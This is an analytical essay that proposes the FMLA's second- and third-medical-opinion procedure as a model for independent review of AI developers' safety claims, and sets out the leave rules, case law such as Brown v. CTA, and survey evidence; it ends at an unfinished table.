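# Second medical opinions under the Family and Medical Leave Act as a model for independent review of AI safety claims

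## The medical rule, the AI problem and how they are compared

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), a United States law of 1993, lets eligible workers take unpaid leave for family and medical reasons without losing their jobs. Under the Act, an employer that doubts a worker's medical form can send the worker to a second doctor and, if the two doctors disagree, to a third whose opinion binds both sides. The employer pays for both extra opinions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also make claims that other people have reason to doubt, chiefly that a new model is safe enough to release. Members of Congress have begun to propose ways for outsiders to check these claims, and the FMLA procedure is one possible design.

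### Medical leave and the doubting employer

Workers can take up to twelve workweeks of FMLA leave in a year for their own serious health condition or to care for a spouse, child or parent who has one. A serious health condition is one that involves inpatient care or continuing treatment. The employer must continue the worker's group health insurance during the leave and afterwards return the worker to the same job or a virtually identical one. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28G* (2025), the law covers private employers with 50 or more employees, and a worker must, among other requirements, have worked for the employer for at least twelve months and for at least 1,250 hours in the past year.

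Before accepting the leave as protected, the employer may ask for a certification, a form in which a health care provider chosen by the worker states when the condition began, how long it will probably last and which medical facts support the leave. The form need not give a diagnosis. Once it is complete, the employer may not ask the provider for further medical information, and the worker's direct supervisor may never contact the provider. So the employer has to plan around an absence based on the judgment of a professional the worker picked. Cohen's *If an Employer Has “A Reason to Doubt the Validity”* lists warning signs such as a podiatrist who certifies heart trouble, a provider with the same surname as the worker, and a chiropractor whose name keeps appearing on near-identical forms from one workforce. Cohen is a lawyer at a leave-management firm and writes to help employers curb abuse,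 so the list is good evidence of what makes employers suspicious but not of how often workers cheat.

Workers normally pay for the first certification themselves, though many believe that the employer pays. The employment lawyer Jeff Nowak, writing on FMLA Insights in 2014, described a worker who refused to hand in her form because her physician wanted $50 to fill it out and she thought her employer should pay. The U.S. Code leaves room for this mistake because it puts the second and third opinions "at the expense of the employer" but does not specify who pays for the first. The Department of Labor's guidance for doctors, *Help for Health Care Providers*, makes the worker responsible for the cost of the certification and any recertification (a renewed form during the same leave year), and the employer responsible for the second and third opinions, including reasonable travel expenses. Nowak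 cautions employers that, outside the FMLA, some states make them pay for medical examinations that they require as a condition of employment.

### What an AI developer claims

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. With a major release, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card's important sentences are its safety claims, which are statements that the model lacks some dangerous capability or that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

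Two releases from September 2026 show one claim of each type. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, which a model would cross if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI could not make that type of claim about hacking, because its *Safety overview* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore based its case for release on protections against misuse, which it believed would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

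In both cases the company wrote the threshold and also judged which side of it the model fell on. Those judgments may still be correct, and developers do sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, one day after reaching that conclusion. But outsiders have little to go on except the company's word. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the laboratories report about their tests. The former policy chief is Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits.

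Publishing more would help only to a limited extent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing detail should stay secret, since a full account of how a model might help a weapons maker could itself help one. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside experts could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that few outside organizations can do rigorous assessments, and that different assessors' results are difficult to compare without technical standards for testing capabilities.

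### Testing a model and auditing a company

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A tester might give the model a program with a hidden security flaw and record whether the model finds it.

The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Suppose the model fails when it can only read the program, but succeeds when the tester lets it run the program and try a hundred times. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would wrongly report that the model lacked the ability. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which summarizes OpenAI's advice on outside testing, compares testing the bare model to crash-testing an engine instead of the car. The organization has spent two years promoting independent verification, so it has a stake in the argument, but on this point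 it agrees with OpenAI.

A compliance audit, by contrast, checks whether a developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. An auditor might ask for dated records showing that, before release, the company ran every biological-weapons test its framework promised. A compliance audit need not include testing the model, so a developer could pass even if its own tests were too weak to find anything. The word "audit" can mean either kind of review. Brundage and colleagues use it broadly, for verifying a company's claims and for evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Fathom uses it narrowly and dismissively, for a review of paperwork, and wants licensed reviewers to examine the models with their own tools.

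Medical leave has rough counterparts to both compliance audits and capability evaluations. An employer can check the paperwork by asking the doctor's office whether the doctor really completed the form. For a second opinion, another doctor assesses the medical question itself. A review of safety claims modeled on FMLA second opinions would therefore be closer to a capability evaluation than to a compliance audit, and would probably face the same difficulties with elicitation.

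### The precedents that AI proposals cite

"Precedent" here means a model for designing rules, not a court decision that binds later courts. The FMLA governs leave from work and does not require AI developers to get second opinions on their safety claims.

Proposals for AI auditing usually cite financial auditing, product testing and aviation as models. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls financial auditing perhaps the closest analogy. Before the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standardized way to verify what companies said about their finances. Markets now rely on shared accounting rules, licensed accountants and an oversight board, though part of this system dates only from after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The usual example of product testing is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to *Frontier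 AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage gave Kahn the example of a new vacuum cleaner, whose buyer need not worry about the battery catching fire because an independent laboratory has tested it.

Brundage and colleagues use aviation as a model and credit its safety record to many overlapping safeguards, including approval of new designs, flight testing and mandatory accident reports. They also draw a warning from the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, and two crashes killed 346 people.

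Other fields could also serve as models for reviewing AI safety claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early call for third-party auditing of developers' claims, pointed to Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) begin with a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into the first TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. An argument for outside verification in Fortune (2026) uses drug trials, Boeing and corporate accounts as comparisons. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and civil aviation, and is unusually frank about the limits of the comparison. It notes that AI capabilities change quickly, which makes it hard to settle what an audit before release should cover, and that there is more disagreement about what to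 measure than in a clinical trial or an airworthiness check. Both objections apply at least as strongly to the FMLA model.

The FMLA seems to be missing from this literature. Two web searches and one search of a large preprint archive found no AI auditing proposal that cites it, though such a limited search could easily miss one. Writing on AI policy that does mention the Act treats it as labor law. The Center for American Progress, for example, lists it among the statutes that might help with AI's effects on workers. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a service that lets people inside AI companies raise concerns with independent experts, has no link to the Act despite its name. The comparison drawn here therefore appears to be new, and critics have not yet had a chance to challenge it.

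The FMLA is a useful model because it covers a different situation from the familiar precedents. Auditors check a public company's accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects the company, while the second-opinion procedure begins when one party doubts one claim. The procedure also sets out in a few lines who pays, who picks the doctor and whose answer is final. AI proposals still differ on such points. According to Fathom, for example, OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, while a draft bill in Congress would have a federal body license the reviewers.

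### Who stands where the worker stands

Applying the rule to AI requires deciding who plays the worker's role and who plays the employer's. There are two sensible ways to assign these roles.

One way to compare the two cases is by role. A worker claims a need for medical leave, supports the claim with evidence from a professional the worker chose, and wants to take leave on that basis. A developer making a safety claim about a new model does much the same. In this comparison, the developer corresponds to the worker, the government or the public to the employer who doubts the claim, and the outside evaluator to the second doctor. Since the employer pays for the second opinion, the government or the public would pay for the outside review.

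The other way to match the parties is by wealth and power. An employer generally has more money than a worker and controls the worker's livelihood. A frontier developer has far more money than the people its model might harm, and it controls access to the model. Matched this way, the developer resembles the employer and should pay for the review.

| | Under the FMLA | In AI, matched by role | In AI, matched by wealth and power |
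|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the first evidence | Worker | Developer | Government or public |
| Pays for the outside review | Employer | Government or public | Developer |

Under the FMLA, the employer is both the doubter and the richer party, so the law's drafters never had to decide which of those facts justified making the employer pay for the second opinion. In AI, the doubter and the richer party are different, so the two matchings give opposite answers about who should pay.

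The worker pays for the first medical certification. This is often misunderstood, and it matters because it suggests that the rule as a whole doesn't assign costs by ability to pay. If it did, the employer would pay for that form too. The worker also pays for a recertification, even when the employer requests it early because new information has cast doubt on the old form, as the regulations in the eCFR allow. The rule seems to make workers pay for evidence from their own doctors and employers pay for any further doctor they call in. If this pattern were applied to AI by wealth, with the developer in the employer's place and the public in the worker's, the public would pay for the developer's own first round of tests, which nobody proposes.

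One could fairly argue that the law may assign costs by ability to pay, leaving cheap steps with the worker and moving expensive ones to the employer. A $50 form is a small burden, whereas Cohen warns employers that a second or third opinion can be "a substantial expenditure". The text of the statute does not settle whether this reading is right.

For the rest of the procedure, matching the parties by role works better than matching them by wealth. Matching by wealth leaves no one in the claimant's position, since the public has made no claim. It would also let the developer choose its own reviewer, because the employer chooses the second doctor under the FMLA. Payment is the exception. If the public must pay each time it doubts a rich company's product, it may stop raising doubts. The FMLA doesn't address this problem because the doubter is the employer, who can usually afford the doctor.

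## The FMLA procedure step by step

The second-opinion procedure comes from a statute and a set of Labor Department regulations. The statute, section 2613 of title 29 of the U.S. Code (reproduced by FindLaw), creates the right to the extra opinions in about a page. The regulations supply most of the detail, and only they contain the 15-day deadline, the protection for the worker during the wait and the penalty for obstructing a third opinion. A lawmaker who copied only section 2613 would therefore get the right to a second opinion without the rules that stop either side from stalling it.

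The table below lists the steps in a claim, from the first form to the worker's return to work. The fitness-for-duty certification in the last row is a statement from the worker's health care provider that the worker can do the job again.

| Step | Who chooses the doctor | Who pays | Time allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certification | Worker | Worker | 15 calendar days from the request | Supports the leave unless the employer has reason to doubt it |
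| Correction of a defective form | Worker | Worker | 7 calendar days | Employer may deny the leave if the defect remains |
| Second opinion | Employer | Employer, including travel | No fixed limit | If it differs from the first, the employer may require a third |
| Third opinion | Worker and employer jointly | Employer, including travel | No fixed limit | Binds both sides |
| Recertification | Worker | Worker | At least 15 calendar days from the request | Employer may not require a second or third opinion |
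| Fitness-for-duty certification | Worker | Worker | Due when the worker seeks to return | Employer may not require a second or third opinion |

### The first certification

The procedure starts when the employer asks the worker for the certification. In most cases it should ask when the worker gives notice of the leave or within five business days after that. If the leave was unforeseen, it should ask within five business days after the leave starts. The employer can also ask later if it begins to question whether the leave is appropriate or why it is lasting so long. When it asks, it must tell the worker what will happen if they don't provide an adequate certification.

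The worker then has 15 calendar days to return the form. The regulations in the eCFR extend this deadline if the worker cannot meet it despite diligent, good-faith efforts, and the employer may allow more time. A form for the worker's own illness must include the basic medical facts and show that the worker cannot perform the essential functions of the job. Some workers need intermittent leave, or separate blocks of time off for one condition, such as a few days whenever a bad back flares up. Their forms must also show why this pattern is medically necessary and estimate how often the episodes will occur and how long each will last. An employer may design its own form but may not demand more information than the regulations list.

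A worker who misses the deadline may lose FMLA protection for the period of the delay. The Department of Labor gives the example of Denise, who was too busy to contact her doctor and returned her form on day 30. Her employer may treat her absences on days 16 to 30 as unprotected, but her leave before and after that period remains protected. In another example, LaDonna told her employer on day 10 that her doctor would be unavailable for another week, and she kept full protection even though she returned the form on day 22. Only a worker who never produces a certification loses protection for the whole leave.

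### Defective and unclear forms

Under the regulations, an employer can't simply reject a certification that is incomplete, meaning it has blank entries, or insufficient, meaning every entry is filled in but the answers are vague, ambiguous or unresponsive. The employer must tell the worker in writing what information is missing, and the worker has seven calendar days to provide it, or longer if the worker can't meet that deadline despite diligent efforts. If the new version still has the defect, the employer may deny the leave.

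This does not allow the employer to ask for unrelated information. In one Department of Labor example, an employer returns the form of a worker recovering from surgery and asks whether she still takes pain medication for an earlier, unrelated injury. She doesn't have to answer, and the employer can't deny her leave for not answering. But a man whose form omits the dates of his wife's planned treatment must supply them.

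After the worker has had a chance to correct the form, the employer may contact the doctor's office to authenticate or clarify it. To authenticate the form, the employer sends the office a copy and asks whether the doctor completed or authorized it. To clarify it, the employer asks about illegible handwriting or the meaning of an answer. Only another health care provider, a human resources professional, a leave administrator or a manager other than the direct supervisor may make the call. Medical privacy law applies, so the doctor may need the worker's permission to talk. The employer can't compel the worker to sign a release, but if the worker refuses and the form remains unclear, the employer may deny the leave.

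None of these steps tests whether the doctor is right. A genuine, legible and complete certification can still be based on a careless examination or a generous diagnosis, and the employer can then challenge it only by getting a second opinion.

### Reason to doubt

An employer can require a second opinion only if it has "reason to doubt ..." of the certification. Neither section 2613 nor the regulation on second opinions defines the phrase. The Employer Handbook's *The FMLA's Second and Third Medical Opinion Process* (2026), a post on an employment lawyer's blog, describes the standard as low but not automatic, and advises employers to write down their specific grounds instead of acting on instinct. It also says that most employers have never requested a second opinion.

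The regulations give an example of doubt in the rule on recertification. If a worker on four weeks' leave for knee surgery plays in the company softball league in the third week, that might be enough to cast doubt on the certification. This example concerns the worker's conduct, but an employer's doubts can also begin with the doctor, as in the Chicago case described below.

### The second opinion

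The employer chooses the second doctor, but the statute rules out anyone it employs on a regular basis. The regulations also rule out doctors the employer regularly contracts with or whose services it otherwise regularly uses. This addition matters because a clinic that examines all of a company's new recruits could lose a valuable customer by giving unwelcome answers, even if none of its doctors are on the company's payroll.

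The regulation makes an exception where access to health care is extremely limited, such as a rural area with no more than one or two doctors in the relevant specialty. As worded, the exception lifts only the ban on doctors whom the employer regularly contracts with or uses, not the ban on doctors it regularly employs. So the operator of a remote mine could send a worker to the only orthopedist in the county, even if it often sends people there, but not to its own staff physician.

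The second doctor gives an opinion on the information in the first certification, such as how long the condition will last or whether the worker needs intermittent leave. The employer can't use the appointment to look into unrelated illnesses, but the second doctor may learn much more than the employer can. If that doctor asks for relevant medical information about the condition, the worker must authorize the original doctor to release it or risk losing the leave.

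The employer must also reimburse the travel expenses of a family member whose illness is the reason for the leave. It may not send anyone beyond normal commuting distance except in very unusual circumstances. On request, it must give the worker a copy of the opinion, normally within five business days, so the worker can find out what the employer's doctor concluded before agreeing on a third doctor. If the illness develops while the patient is abroad, the employer must accept first, second and third opinions from providers who practice in that country. The worker must supply a translation if the employer asks for one.

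### Leave while the opinion is pending

The worker can take leave while waiting for the second or third opinion, even if the employer's doubts are well founded. During that time, the worker has a provisional right to everything the Act provides, including continued group health benefits.

If the opinions don't support the claim, the employer cannot count the absence as FMLA leave. It can treat the time as paid or unpaid leave under its established policies. The worker therefore risks taking leave that turns out to have had no FMLA protection. How serious that risk is depends on the employer's policies, and the regulation on second opinions doesn't require the employer to excuse the absences.

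The regulations set no deadline for completing the second or third opinion. The employer has a reason to book the appointment promptly because it must cover for the absent worker in the meantime. A worker who expects an unfavorable opinion has less reason to hurry, though the rules on good faith partly make up for this.

### The third opinion

If the second doctor disagrees with the first, the employer may require a third opinion. The statute uses "may" for both the second and third opinions, and courts disagree on whether an employer that skips the procedure can contest the certification later.

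The worker and the employer choose or approve the third doctor together. Here the statute does not repeat its ban on doctors whom the employer regularly employs, presumably because a worker who distrusts a company doctor can refuse to approve one. But both sides must try in good faith to agree, and the regulation gives examples of how each might fail to do so. A worker may be acting in bad faith by refusing to see any doctor in the relevant specialty. An employer may be acting in bad faith by rejecting everyone on a worker's list of suitable specialists, none of whom the worker has seen before.

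An employer that does not try in good faith to agree on a third doctor must abide by the first certification, from the worker's doctor. A worker who does not try in good faith must abide by the second, from the employer's doctor. This default requires no fine or hearing, and neither side gains by blocking the choice. The two sides can still dispute who was at fault, and a court may have to settle that years later.

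The text does not require the third doctor to choose between the two earlier opinions. If the worker's doctor certifies a need for four days off a month and the employer's doctor finds no need at all, the third doctor could decide on two days, and both sides would have to accept that. The third opinion binds them only on the medical information in the certification, not on other questions such as whether the worker has put in the 1,250 hours that the Act requires.

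### A bus operator in Chicago

LAW.co's *Russia Brown v. CTA* (2026) reprints a decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, in a case that followed the FMLA procedure from the first form almost to the end. Russia Brown drove buses for the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA), which used an outside company, ReedGroup, to run its FMLA leave. On June 9, 2020, Brown applied for intermittent leave for "random back pains", and ReedGroup asked for a medical certification the same day.

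Brown sent a certification from a chiropractor. The Department of Labor counts chiropractors among the health care providers who can certify leave, though only "with limitations". This chiropractor had certified CTA employees unusually often and frequently gave opinions outside his specialty, so ReedGroup generally required a second opinion when it received one of his forms. In July, Brown saw an orthopedist for the second opinion, and the orthopedist concluded that Brown did not qualify for the leave.

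ReedGroup's vendor then sent Brown a letter explaining how to schedule an appointment for a third opinion, and called him. Brown did not respond. In December 2020, about six months after the application, ReedGroup relied instead on the orthopedist's opinion and denied the leave.

By October, Brown had also called in 24 days of FMLA leave to his garage but not to ReedGroup, although the CTA's rules required him to report to both. An employee who reported only to the garage could miss work without using up any of the annual FMLA allowance. The CTA regarded this as falsification and fired Brown for it in January 2021. He sued, claiming among other things that the CTA had interfered with his FMLA rights.

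The trial court ruled against Brown without a trial, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed on June 24, 2026. To win the interference claim, he had to show that he was entitled to the leave. He had never completed the third medical assessment, and the court quoted the regulation that a worker who doesn't try in good faith to agree on a doctor is bound by the second certification. Brown argued that the CTA had obstructed him by breaking off contact and then canceling his appointment. But he cited no evidence of the cancellation, and according to the record, he called to schedule the appointment only after months of inaction had led to the denial.

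The decision is strong authority that a worker who ignores the third step can lose the whole claim. It stretches the regulation slightly, because the text penalizes a failure to agree on a doctor, while the vendor's letter gave instructions for scheduling an appointment. The court applied the penalty without discussing the difference. The case is less informative on other points because Brown's lawyers broke the trial court's rules on citing evidence, and the court therefore treated the CTA's account of its letter and call as admitted. A worker with telephone records and a better-prepared case might get a different result.

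The court also did not decide whether the chiropractor's history was a sufficient reason to doubt Brown's own certification. It did not discuss provisional entitlement either, even though all 24 absences came before ReedGroup denied the leave. The case therefore offers little guidance on what a worker may safely do during the wait. At most, it suggests a worker should keep following the employer's reporting rules, which the regulations generally require anyway.

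The decision appears to be precedential, although The Employer Handbook calls it non-precedential, meaning that later courts need not follow it. The Seventh Circuit issues nonprecedential rulings as unsigned orders that carry a notice of their status. Judge St. Eve signed this opinion, and it has no such notice. Inman (2026), in *Littler Lightbulb*, also cites it from the Federal Reporter, the series that publishes precedential appeals decisions.

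### Where the employer has no right to a second doctor

An employer may require a second opinion on a new certification but not on a recertification. The employer may generally ask for a recertification no more than once every 30 days, and only in connection with an absence. If the original certification gives a minimum duration longer than 30 days, the employer has to wait until that period ends. For example, if a worker is certified as unable to work for 40 days, the employer ordinarily can't ask for a recertification before day 40. For longer conditions, including lifelong ones, the employer may ask every six months when the worker is absent.

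The employer can ask sooner if the worker seeks an extension, if circumstances have changed significantly, or if new information casts doubt on the leave. Circumstances would have changed if, for example, a migraine sufferer's form predicted absences of one or two days but the last two attacks each lasted four. The employer may send the doctor a record of the absences and ask whether the pattern fits the condition. A doctor might find that question awkward if the patient's migraines keep falling next to scheduled days off. But the worker chooses and pays the doctor, and the employer must accept the answer. In the softball example, the employer could demand a new form but could not send the player to a second doctor to check it.

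For a long illness, this restriction lasts only until the next leave year. The regulations then let the employer require a new certification and seek second and third opinions on it, as with the original. A worker with a chronic condition may therefore have to get new medical opinions each year.

The rules for returning to work are stricter still. An employer may require a fitness-for-duty certification if it has a uniform policy of requiring one from workers in the same occupation with the same condition. The worker chooses the provider and pays for the certification, including travel. The employer may contact the provider to authenticate or clarify the certification, but it may not delay the worker's return in the meantime or require another opinion. It can keep a worker out until the certification arrives if it gave proper notice of the requirement. A worker who provides neither this certification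 nor a new medical certification when the leave ends can lose their job.

A further exception covers leave to care for an injured or ill member of the armed forces. The employer may not seek a second opinion if the certifying provider belongs to the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs or the military's TRICARE health network, or is a private provider authorized by TRICARE. This holds even if the employer has strong reason to doubt the provider's judgment. The employer may seek a second opinion if the certification comes from any other private provider.

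### The contrast with disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) uses a different procedure for medical evidence. It prohibits discrimination against workers with disabilities and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes to a job or workplace that let a disabled person do the work. The employer pays for any medical examination it requires and chooses the provider. That provider may be the employer's own, which the FMLA forbids for a second opinion.

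The main check on the employer is that the examination must relate to the job and be consistent with business necessity. In the eCFR's example, an employer may send a warehouse laborer whose back impairment affects lifting to an orthopedist, but may not require an HIV test unrelated to the impairment or the job.

The ADA and its regulations do not address second opinions. According to an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra, guidance from the federal agency that enforces the ADA suggests that employers may require them in some cases, such as when the worker's provider lacks expertise in the condition or the evidence isn't credible. The employer should first explain what is wrong with the worker's documents and give the worker a reasonable chance to add to them. The employer does not have to provide the accommodation in the meantime, whereas a worker can already be on leave while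 an FMLA certification is in dispute.

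## How second opinions have worked in practice

Employers have had a right to second opinions since 1993, but there is little evidence on how they use it. Much of that evidence comes from employers, unions and lawyers who wrote to the Department of Labor when it was reviewing the rules. Surveys have covered second opinions only briefly, and most of the research on whether doctors agree concerns disability benefits, not medical leave.

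### How often employers use them

The fullest account from people who had dealt with the procedure is the Department of Labor's *Family and Medical Leave Act Regulations*, a 2007 report on public comments the department had requested. The law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that second opinions "are rarely used". Zimbrick, Inc. had never requested one, and Yellow Book USA considered them too expensive. Honda and the United States Postal Service clearly did use them, since Honda gave an average price and the Postal Service complained that willing doctors were getting harder to find, though it kept no numbers on how often doctors refused. Most of the employers who commented wanted the rules changed, so their comments are more reliable as a record of their complaints than as a measure of how common the problems were.

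*Employee and Worksite Perspectives of the Family and Medical Leave Act* (Brown, Herr and colleagues, 2020) reports that 34.5% of covered worksites surveyed in 2018 found second and third opinions somewhat or very helpful, the lowest score of the eight provisions in the survey. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so second opinions may not rank below the exception for highly paid key employees, which scored 36.3%. They do rank well below ordinary medical certification, which scored 52.1%.

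A low score could mean that second opinions work badly or that few worksites have tried them. Respondents could answer "not applicable", and it is unclear whether the percentages exclude those answers. In an earlier survey, in 2000, the exception for key employees came last, according to the Department of Labor's *Administering Family and Medical Leave by Covered Establishments*.

In 2018, 8.5% of worksites (about 3% to 14%, given the margin of error) said they paid for second or third certifications. The law requires employers to pay for these, so the other worksites had presumably never ordered one, had no policy on it or misunderstood the rule. Misunderstanding can't be ruled out, because 11.2% said they paid for the first certification, which the FMLA does not require employers to do. The 8.5% figure is consistent with second opinions being rare, but it does not measure how many employers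 order them.

The Department of Labor's *2017 Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) Survey* covers who pays for second opinions and whether they help, but not how often worksites require them. It also includes a question about why employers suspected misuse of leave, and one possible answer is that they doubted a certification. The next questions are about confirmed misuse and discipline. A question about whether the employer then sent the worker to another doctor would have filled much of this gap.

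The survey also left out public employers. Interviewers ended the questionnaire if the respondent worked for a post office, a public school or any level of government. The survey therefore excluded the Postal Service and the Chicago Transit Authority, both of which are known to have used the procedure.

The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement 1235-0003* (2023), which estimates the paperwork that the FMLA creates, gives no separate figure for second opinions. It assumes 7.2 million original medical certifications a year and adds 15%, or about 1.08 million, for "second or third opinions and recertifications". The 15% is a planning assumption rather than a count, and recertifications probably make up most of the 1.08 million, because an employer can ask for them every six months or sooner.

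Few private worksites report denying leave on medical grounds, however many second opinions employers order. Brown and colleagues found that 3.5% of covered worksites had denied any FMLA application in the past year. About a fifth of those had denied one because the illness did not qualify as a serious health condition, so less than 1% of all covered worksites had denied leave for that reason.

### Why many employers avoid them

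Honda told the Department of Labor that second and third opinions cost it an average of over $700 each. That would be roughly $1,100 today if prices for these examinations have only kept up with general inflation. By comparison, doctors were charging Sun Microsystems employees between $25 and $200 to fill out the first certification. A second opinion may still cost less than months of disputed absences, but the employer has to pay before it knows whether its doubts are justified.

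Several employers had trouble finding a doctor for a second opinion. The law firm Coolidge Wall wrote that this was difficult even in larger cities. FNG Human Resources could not find local providers willing to call another provider's diagnosis wrong. An airline employers' group wanted to use doctors who already worked with its members, because they knew what airline jobs involve. The rule against regularly used doctors protects the second doctor's independence, but it also excludes some of the doctors who know the work best.

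Others mentioned delay and the effect on morale. *Second and Third Opinions*, from DMEC, the trade body for absence managers, attributes employers' reluctance partly to unfamiliarity with the process. Cohen's column for DMEC, also titled *Second and Third Opinions*, advises employers to save this "often-costly tool" for their most favorable cases. Both DMEC and Cohen recommend the procedure, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

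Employers also cannot require a second opinion on a recertification, even though a suspicious pattern of absences often takes months to appear. The Postal Service argued in 2007 that if it could get a second opinion later, it would accept more doubtful certifications at the start and spare those workers a second examination. The National Partnership for Women & Families replied that extending the procedure would unfairly burden people taking leave they were entitled to. The rule has not changed, so an employer has to decide whether to pay for a second opinion when it knows least about how the worker will use the leave.

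Even when an employer wins, the dispute may not be over. The Postal Service and the energy company Exelon complained that some workers lost on the second or third opinion and then submitted a new certification from their original doctor for the same condition. Cohen points out in *Making Full Use of a Second or Third Opinion under the FMLA* that the regulations make the third opinion "final and binding" but don't specify for how long. An employer could spend $1,400 on two opinions and face the same question a few months later.

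Some employers challenged certifications in cheaper ways than getting a second opinion. The flight attendants' union told the department that its members' employer simply rejected applications when the company's medical staff disagreed with the worker's doctor. The machinists' union described companies that found one fault after another with a form until the doctor or the worker gave up. The rules now require the employer to state in writing what is missing. Still, the small number of second opinions is not good evidence that employers accept what the first doctor wrote.

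### Going to court without a second opinion

An employer that doubts a certification can also refuse the leave and contest the illness if the worker sues. Whether it can do this without first seeking a second opinion is disputed, and the disagreement is over the word "may" in the statute. On one reading, the second opinion is an extra option, and the employer keeps its other ways to challenge the certification. On the other, the second opinion is the only way to challenge it, so an employer that doesn't ask for one has to accept what the worker's doctor certified.

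Workers' lawyers usually cite Sims v. Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District (1998), in which a federal trial court in California adopted the second reading. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the appeals courts have favored employers. In Stekloff v. St. John's Mercy (2000), the Eighth Circuit declined to hold that an employer that does not get a second opinion loses its right to contest a certification. The Fourth Circuit took the same view in Rhoads v. FDIC (2001).

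The Fourth Circuit ruled the same way in Mezu v. Morgan State University in 2012. As Business Management Daily's *FMLA* describes the case, a mother asked for leave to care for her adult daughter after brain surgery. The employer refused because it believed the daughter could look after herself, which would make the mother ineligible. When the mother sued, the employer subpoenaed the daughter's medical records. The court rejected the mother's argument that the employer had given up its right to contest her daughter's condition by not requesting a second opinion at the time.

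The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, held in Perez v. Barrick Goldstrike Mines (2024) that an employer can contest a certification without contrary medical evidence. Sims seems unlikely to survive that ruling. The appeals decisions described here all favor the employer, though lawyers still speak of a split among the courts.

These rulings weaken the procedure. In Mezu, the employer used the lawsuit to demand medical records it could not have requested during certification. It also avoided paying for another doctor, though it took on legal costs and the risk of losing. Kennedy Reeve & Knoll, a firm that had represented workers, complained to the Department of Labor in 2007 that many employers now skipped the procedure and litigated instead, at great expense to everyone. The firm wanted the department to make the procedure compulsory.

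Courts are also slow. In the Chicago bus case, the second doctor saw the worker within two months of his application, but the appeals court did not rule until six years after he applied. A law that copied the FMLA for AI would have to specify whether a government that skips the outside review can still challenge a developer's safety claim in court. If it can, the review may go unused for the same reasons.

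### How far doctors agree

A second opinion is most informative when competent doctors who examine the same patient usually reach the same conclusion, but doctors assessing whether someone can work often disagree.

*Inter-rater agreement of disability evaluation* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries in which two or more professionals assessed the same claimants or case descriptions. Sixteen of the studies concerned assessments for insurance, and their median reliability was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no better than chance. The other seven, done in research settings, had a median of 0.76. Reliability was higher when assessors used a standardized instrument. The difference suggests that disagreement comes partly from how doctors carry out the assessment, not only from how hard the question is.

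*The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (2026) explains the difference between reliability and agreement. Suppose two doctors rank ten workers in the same order, but one always rates their capacity for work 30 percentage points higher. Their ratings reliably distinguish the workers, but the doctors disagree on how much each worker can do. Agreement matters more for a decision about leave.

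Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, measured reliability and agreement in two Swiss studies. Psychiatrists interviewed 30 disability benefit claimants in the first study and 40 in the second. Three psychiatrists then watched a video of each interview and rated the claimant's capacity for work from 0% to 100%. Reliability was about 0.43 in the first study and 0.44 in the second. Any two psychiatrists' ratings were within 25 percentage points of each other in 62% of comparisons in the first study. The psychiatrists had more training for the second study, where the figure was 74%, but about a quarter of pairs still differed by more than 25 points.

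The psychiatrists in both studies used a functional interview, a partly structured conversation about the claimant's job and what the claimant can still do. *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* (von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed the data and found better agreement where interviews had more functional content. This is an association, so something else about those interviews or claimants may explain it.

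These results apply only loosely to the FMLA. A second doctor may have an easier question to answer, such as whether someone can lift boxes three weeks after knee surgery, and mental disorders are probably harder to assess than a broken leg. But FMLA doctors examine the worker separately and on different days, which adds a source of disagreement that the Swiss video studies largely removed.

Second opinions probably work worst for intermittent leave, because the doctor has to predict how often a condition will flare up. In its comments to the Department of Labor, the American Academy of Family Physicians argued that "unknown" is the appropriate answer for conditions such as migraine. When the first doctor can only guess, a second doctor will have to guess as well.

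One reply is that the procedure needs a tie-break because doctors disagree. To see how much the third opinion helps, suppose the first doctor has certified the leave, each doctor has the same chance p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The worker loses only if both the second and third doctors reject the claim, so a justified leave survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and an unjustified one fails with probability p².

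| Chance that each doctor is right | Justified leave survives | Unjustified leave fails |
|---|---|---|
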